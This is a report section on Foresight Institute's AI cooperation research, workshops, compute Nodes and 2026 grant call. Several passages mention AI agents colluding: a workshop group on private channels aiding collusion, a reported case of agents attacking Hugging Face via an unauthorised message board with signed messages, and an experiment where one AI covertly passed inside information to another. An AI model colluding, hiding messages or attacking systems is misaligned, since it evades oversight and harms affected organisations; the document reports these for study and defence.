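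Under the compromise, somebody must also decide which models people may download. If tests show that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer should keep the weights closed and offer supervised access instead. Even people with home clusters would then need permission to use the model. As frontier models become more dangerous, a responsible policy would keep the models people can run themselves further behind the frontier.

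## The groups, grants and workspaces that organise the research

The Foresight Institute organises its research on intelligent cooperation through seminars, workshops, small grants and, since April 2026, two shared offices that are meant to have their own computing clusters. In the first half of 2026, Foresight put its total grant funding at about $3 million a year, around a thousandth of the cost of a new frontier model. That total also covered research on brains, ageing and nanotechnology.

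### Seminars and workshops

Foresight Institute held a yearly strategy meeting on AGI from 2017 to 2019. It says the meetings covered policy for different timelines, coordination between actors such as the United States and China, and ways to turn rivalry into cooperation. A more technical seminar group of computer scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs followed in 2021. Its speakers included people from the tradition that *Gaming the future* criticises. *Iterate The Game*, Foresight's recording on the tenth chapter, features Hanson and Stuart Armstrong, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

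A workshop on cryptography, security and AI followed in San Francisco in October 2022. About sixty people came, many of them from blockchain companies. Three came from Worldcoin, which scans people's eyes to verify that each account belongs to a different person. Duettmann and King summarise the talks in *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop*, and not all of them favoured blockchains. The independent engineer Kate Sills pointed out that cryptographic tools are cheap while decentralised blockchains are costly. To prove that a contract existed on a certain date, for example, people can rely on one company's timestamp as long as they can switch to a competitor when its service is down. Being able to switch providers can sometimes replace decentralisation for much less money.

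The 2023 workshop, at the Internet Archive in San Francisco, ended with a vote on projects, won by a tool for mapping arguments, a private AI assistant and a study of collusion between AI systems. Duettmann and colleagues report that the collusion group considered whether private communication channels and lasting identities might help agents collude. The group suggested changing the mix of agents regularly and adding some to supervise the others, but worried that tools for detecting collusion could also be used for surveillance. Its concerns about channels and identities proved sensible three years later, when the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had an unauthorised message board and some signed their messages so that others could recognise them.

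In 2023, another group tried to define boundaries precisely enough for machines to respect them. One of its approaches used Markov blankets, a statistical way of finding where a thing ends. A cell's membrane is its Markov blanket if someone who knows the membrane's state can learn nothing more about the inside from the surroundings. In autumn 2026, Foresight was still asking for proposals to formalise and test boundaries.

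In 2024 the workshops moved closer to the subjects that governments and large laboratories work on. Foresight Institute lists sessions on hardware governance and on protecting the weights of frontier models, and its *Foresight Intelligent Cooperation Workshop 2024* (2024) includes working groups on international evaluation standards and coordination between countries. Foresight also has many other interests, and its *Workshops* lists events since 2024 on space, longevity, nanomachines and brain-computer interfaces.

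Two workshops in July 2026 returned to cooperation and decentralisation. One of them, Foresight Institute's *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop* in Berlin, was due to have about eighty attendees. It offered $10,000 for the project that attendees liked best and let participants stay for a few weeks to work at the Berlin office. One talk covered using zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to verify an AI system's safety properties.

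The other workshop, held in Seoul, was part of Foresight's Supercooperation series on how AI could help large groups deliberate and decide. Foresight ran it with the Cooperative AI Foundation, with sponsorship from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The one-day programme described in Foresight Institute's *Supercooperation* combined talks by tool developers with sessions on concentrated power and on what works in existing democracies.

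The most impressive example discussed there was Team Mirai, a Japanese political party. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026), a citizen tells the party's chatbot about a problem, and the chatbot asks questions and drafts a proposal. The party receives the AI's summary only if the citizen confirms it is accurate. If enough people support the idea, the party's lawmakers may submit it to parliament. Team Mirai won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026 with almost 7 per cent of the vote, so its system is more than a demonstration. But many of its bills are uncontroversial, such as one to offer HPV vaccination to men. On divisive issues, the party holds a direct vote and does nothing unless there is consensus.

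The day ended with 57 participants, including people who build AI cooperation tools, voting on 33 statements. They agreed most widely that most current tools of this kind will fail under real political incentives. This fits the earlier trials of AI mediation, in which nobody had to give anything up. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment*, put the odds of things going well at about one in five.

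### A map of the problems

By 2022 the field covered so many subjects that it was hard to see how they fitted together. Ying Tong Lai of the cryptocurrency company Electric Coin presented an early map of it at that year's workshop. Linda Petrini built the current version, the *Tech Tree for Secure Multipolar AI*, with funding from the Future of Life Institute. Its five goals are a cooperative AI ecosystem, private collaboration, secure and robust AI, transparent and verifiable AI, and aligned agents. On the tree, black marks technical capabilities, orange marks challenges that block progress, and green marks possible solutions.

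A cooperative ecosystem, for example, presumably needs agents that can learn from dealing with one another. One challenge on the tree is that such learning can lead to selfish or oscillating behaviour instead of stable cooperation. Suppose two delivery robots meet head-on in a corridor with two lanes. Each learns that its lane is blocked and moves to the other, so they block each other again, and this can go on forever. A simple solution is to have each robot switch lanes with probability one half. Each attempt then has a 50 per cent chance of putting them in different lanes, so the chance that they are still stuck after ten attempts is less than one in a thousand.

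Random switching doesn't address selfishness. Solving the prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs or letting the agents verify each other's commitments. The tree therefore combines two separate challenges, and a funder could solve either without making progress on the other.

The tree's most practical use is probably to show who is working on what. It lists groups such as OpenMined, the non-profit behind PySyft, a widely used tool for training models on private data. OpenMined's founder, Andrew Trask, gave a talk in April 2026 that Foresight Institute published as "It's Time to Harvest the Secure AI Tech Tree". The title suggests he thinks some of these technologies are ready to use.

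### Desks and processors

The Nodes in San Francisco and Berlin officially opened on 1 April 2026, according to *A Node Manager's Diary* by Royes, who manages the Berlin Node. Researchers can apply for a grant, free office space, computing time or any combination of these. Foresight also pays for grantees to travel to its events and puts them in touch with advisers. It strongly prefers applicants who will work at a Node regularly or come for intensive periods, because it expects much of the value to come from conversations between scheduled events. It also holds smaller gatherings, such as an evening in Berlin on trustworthy agents that drew 26 people, described in *Foresight‘s AI Salon with Aurélien Nicolas*.

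The computing hardware took longer to set up than the office space. Before the Berlin launch, Foresight Institute (2026) told visitors that private on-site hardware was "coming online soon". In its invitation to the San Francisco launch, *Foresight's San Francisco AI Node*, the institute said it was still building the cluster and looking for someone to run it. The autumn call for proposals offers access to private clusters but doesn't give their size, an odd omission for a programme that prioritises local compute.

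Foresight also decides who gets computing time on a Node's cluster, so a member is more like a cloud customer than someone who owns a computer at home. She is better off than a cloud customer in some ways, because a non-profit that shares her aims has little reason to raise the price, and she can visit the building where her data is. But she could lose access if Foresight ran short of money or changed its priorities.

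Independent Nodes would reduce this dependence. The first, which Foresight calls a community xNode, is in Cape Town and involves the Cape Institute for Safe AI. Foresight offers suitable teams elsewhere advice on hardware, a little seed funding and a place in its network. In *Today is a big day for Foresight*, Royes describes the long-term aim as a global network of Nodes that share compute "where aligned" while each keeps its own character and governance.

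Sharing clusters could let Nodes run jobs that are too large for any one of them alone. Suppose two Nodes each have a job that needs both clusters on one day in five. If their needs are independent, the jobs would conflict on only about one day in twenty-five. The Nodes would still need a rule for those days, an agreement on who pays for electricity, and a way for either Node to refuse a project it considers dangerous. A project that sends private data to another Node's cluster also loses some of the privacy that local compute is supposed to provide.

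No one has the authority to impose such rules on independent Nodes, so the network would be a small trial of voluntary cooperation. If a few friendly non-profits can't agree on how to share processors, that would be a bad sign for larger schemes. Success would be weaker evidence about those schemes, because the Nodes have similar aims and little to gain by cheating.

### The autumn 2026 call

The new call replaces a programme with quarterly deadlines, the last of which was at the end of June. Several of the terms have changed:

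| | Quarterly rounds | Autumn call |
|---|---|---|
| Typical grant | $10,000–100,000 | $30,000–100,000 |
| Deadline | End of each quarter | 31 October 2026 |
| Time for review | About two months | About three months |
| Open source | Preferred, with exceptions | Required for code, data and outputs |
| AI security | First of seven focus areas | No longer a separate area |
| AI safety criteria | Did not apply to longevity or nanotechnology | No stated exemption |

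Foresight Institute's staff read each proposal first and send the strong ones to technical advisers. The institute says it looks for a good fit with one of the areas, a large effect on existential risk from AI, milestones within one to three years, and people who can do the work. It welcomes risky ideas and prefers projects that use AI to automate work instead of paying for a large team. Overheads can be at most 10 per cent of direct research costs. If reviews take three months as planned, applicants should hear back around the end of January 2027.

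Foresight's decision to drop AI security as a separate area is surprising, since Peterson and colleagues treated secure computers as a precondition for everything else. Foresight says it chose largely neglected areas that it is well placed to fund. That may be a good reason, because AI companies now do a great deal of security work themselves.

The call's second part, after local compute, covers cooperation between agents, insurance, and what the Foresight Institute calls human empowerment. Foresight's *II. Coordination and accountability* gives three reasons to keep a decision under human control. Human control may produce better results, it may be right in itself, as when a judge passes sentence even if a machine would do it better, or giving it up may be irreversible. In other cases, Foresight thinks insisting on human control may waste the benefits of AI.

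Irreversibility is hard to judge one decision at a time. A company can take back any single task from an AI system, but it may be unable to take back all of them once its staff have forgotten how to do the work. A rule that protects only irreversible decisions could therefore allow gradual disempowerment.

Foresight also wants ways to detect hollow oversight, in which a person formally approves what an AI does but has no real influence. Suppose a bank employee has to review 400 AI loan decisions in an eight-hour day, which leaves her 72 seconds for each. The bank could mix in fifty decisions it knows are wrong. If she approves forty-five of them, her review catches only about one error in ten, and the bank should either give her more time or stop claiming that a person is in charge. Many organisations could use a tool for running such tests, and a small grant would easily pay for it.

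The third part, Foresight Institute's *III. AI-first science*, has little to do with cooperation. It invites projects on nanotechnology, whole-brain simulation, and replacing, enhancing or preserving the body. Foresight connects brain simulation to AI safety by arguing that a human-like digital mind might be easier to align with human values and could compete with AGI. It makes no comparable argument for preserving organs, which it wants so that people alive today can reach a good future. The call no longer exempts such work from the AI safety criteria, so either reviewers will ignore a criterion or these projects will struggle to meet it.

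The open-source rule lets everyone use what a grant has paid for, including people who will never visit a Node, but it could also cause trouble. Foresight asks for ways to give insurers information about AI laboratories without leaking their secrets, and a project that used real secrets could hardly publish all its data. A tool that finds software flaws is dangerous to publish before anyone has fixed the flaws. The earlier rounds allowed for such cases by making openness a preference rather than a requirement, which seems the better policy.

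### Grantees and their published work

Foresight lists thirty earlier grantees and six newer ones on the page for the call, mostly by name and institution and without amounts. Several of them have published work that bears directly on intelligent cooperation:

- Gernot Heiser of UNSW Sydney leads the work on seL4, the kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness, and on LionsOS, the operating system built on it.
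- Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford led the experiment in which one AI passed inside information about Microsoft to another by mentioning clouds.
- Chandler Smith, whom the page for the earlier rounds lists under the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the first author of the report on the Concordia Contest, which tested how well agents cooperate with strangers.
- OpenMined develops PySyft.

This is a strong list, but it is hard to say how much of the work happened because of Foresight. seL4's developers finished their first proof of correctness in 2009, fourteen years before Foresight launched its AI safety grants. The others also had institutional support, and a grant of less than $100,000 may have paid for a small part of a project or for something else. Results from the newer grantees are likely to take longer, since the Nodes opened only in April.

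Foresight could make its record much easier to judge by publishing a table of grants, amounts and resulting papers. It already requires grantees to report how they spent the money and what progress they made, so it presumably has most of this information.

### Other organisations

The Institute for Decentralized AI, a Cosmos Institute project with money from the AI Safety Fund, focuses on security for agent networks that nobody controls as a whole. When it launched in September 2025, it advertised five funded visits of six to twelve months, four at Oxford and one at Stanford. It justified the work by pointing out that most agents run without access controls or proper logs.

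The Institute for Decentralized AI lists anomaly detection across many organisations as one of its research topics. Suppose an agent tries 40 stolen passwords at each of 50 companies. No single company would see much that is unusual, but together they would see 2,000 attempts. The difficulty is combining the warnings without making every company show its records to the others or to a central authority. This programme is narrower than Foresight's and probably more useful in the near future, because networks of agents with many owners already exist.

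The AI Safety Fund, which helped finance the institute, began in 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists. These companies have therefore helped, at least indirectly, to fund an institute that wants to reduce their dominance.

The Cooperative AI Foundation puts more effort into training researchers, and it does not require them to favour any particular pattern of ownership. It has announced fourteen new PhD fellows, and it also awards research grants and holds regular seminars. Its latest work includes CoopEval, a framework for comparing mechanisms that might get AI agents to cooperate. Participants at its summer school spend half the time developing a project proposal in teams (Cooperative AI Foundation, *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap*, 2026). The foundation has also supported a fellowship in Cape Town, with mentors from Google DeepMind,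 MIT and several other universities (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*).

Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind recently joined the foundation's board, giving it close ties to a leading laboratory and access to expertise that Foresight would find hard to match. These ties may also make the foundation less inclined to ask whether such laboratories should have so much power, although it helped run a workshop on that question in Seoul.

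At the MIT Media Lab, Singh and colleagues treat decentralised AI as a problem of technical standards. A standard can spread without a grant-maker choosing who takes part, but only if enough people find it useful.

Companies such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis train large models over the internet, which none of these groups attempts. Pluralis sent two people to the Seoul workshop. They have more machines than a charity could afford, and anyone can download and test their models, but the companies need investors or customers. Organisers of networks that pay contributors in tokens also gain by announcing ambitious training runs, whether or not they complete them, because a token's price depends partly on expectations.

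### Small bets and shared assumptions

Three million dollars a year would pay for 30 to 100 grants of $30,000 to $100,000 each. A grant of $100,000 might support one researcher for a year. That is enough for a proof, a simulation with small models or a draft insurance contract, but far too little to train a competitive model or build an active shield.

Small grants can still be a good way to look for ideas. If Foresight makes sixty grants and each has a 5 per cent chance of producing something that a larger funder takes up, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95 per cent. But the larger funder would probably be a government, a big foundation or an AI company, so a programme that aims to disperse power will often have to persuade people who already have a lot of it if its ideas are to matter.

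Some of Foresight's funders have a commercial interest in its conclusions. It named Protocol Labs, Gigafund and 100 Plus Capital, alongside private donors, as funders of the earlier rounds. Protocol Labs created Filecoin, a blockchain network on which people rent out storage. The Filecoin Foundation and Agoric, a smart-contract company, helped pay for the 2023 workshop. Miller is Agoric's chief scientist and a senior fellow at Foresight. He chaired that workshop, co-wrote the book with Foresight's chief executive and is listed as an earlier grantee.

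Foresight publishes all these connections, and many of the people who know most about smart contracts naturally work for companies that sell them. It also funds people who disagree with it, including Hendrycks, another earlier grantee, whose plan for deterrence between states is very different from Foresight's approach.

Shared assumptions are more likely to affect which questions researchers ask than whether they answer them honestly. In its call on local compute, Foresight Institute asks for economic models "that show how the hardware can pay for itself". At present most home clusters probably can't pay for themselves, because data centres produce tokens much more cheaply. An applicant who found this out would have done useful work, but not what Foresight asked for. The call on human empowerment is much better designed, because in it Foresight asks when human control helps and when it does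 not.

Participants can raise doubts more easily in the workshops than in public. Most discussions follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This encourages people to be frank about their own projects, but readers of a summary cannot ask the sceptics for their evidence. The poll in Seoul was a good compromise, since it made the group's doubts public without naming anyone.

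A central grant-maker can promote decentralisation without contradiction, but people with good ideas need other funders to turn to. Foresight helps by offering to pass applications to Lightcone Commons, which may also fund them. However, the organisations in this field overlap a great deal. The Future of Life Institute paid for the tech tree and sponsored the Seoul workshop, which the Cooperative AI Foundation co-hosted, and Foresight's call draws on a research map by the Institute for Decentralized AI. Funders with similar views may all reject the same unfashionable proposal. Foresight also gives unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, so they can't tell whether their idea was bad or just didn't fit.

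Foresight could set aside a tenth of its budget, about $300,000 a year, for projects that try to prove its assumptions wrong, and let outsiders choose them. An obvious candidate is a small version of the missing experiment on mutual checks between agents from different developers. Another project would follow a hundred owners of home clusters for a year and record how often they use the clusters, what they pay and whether they go back to renting.
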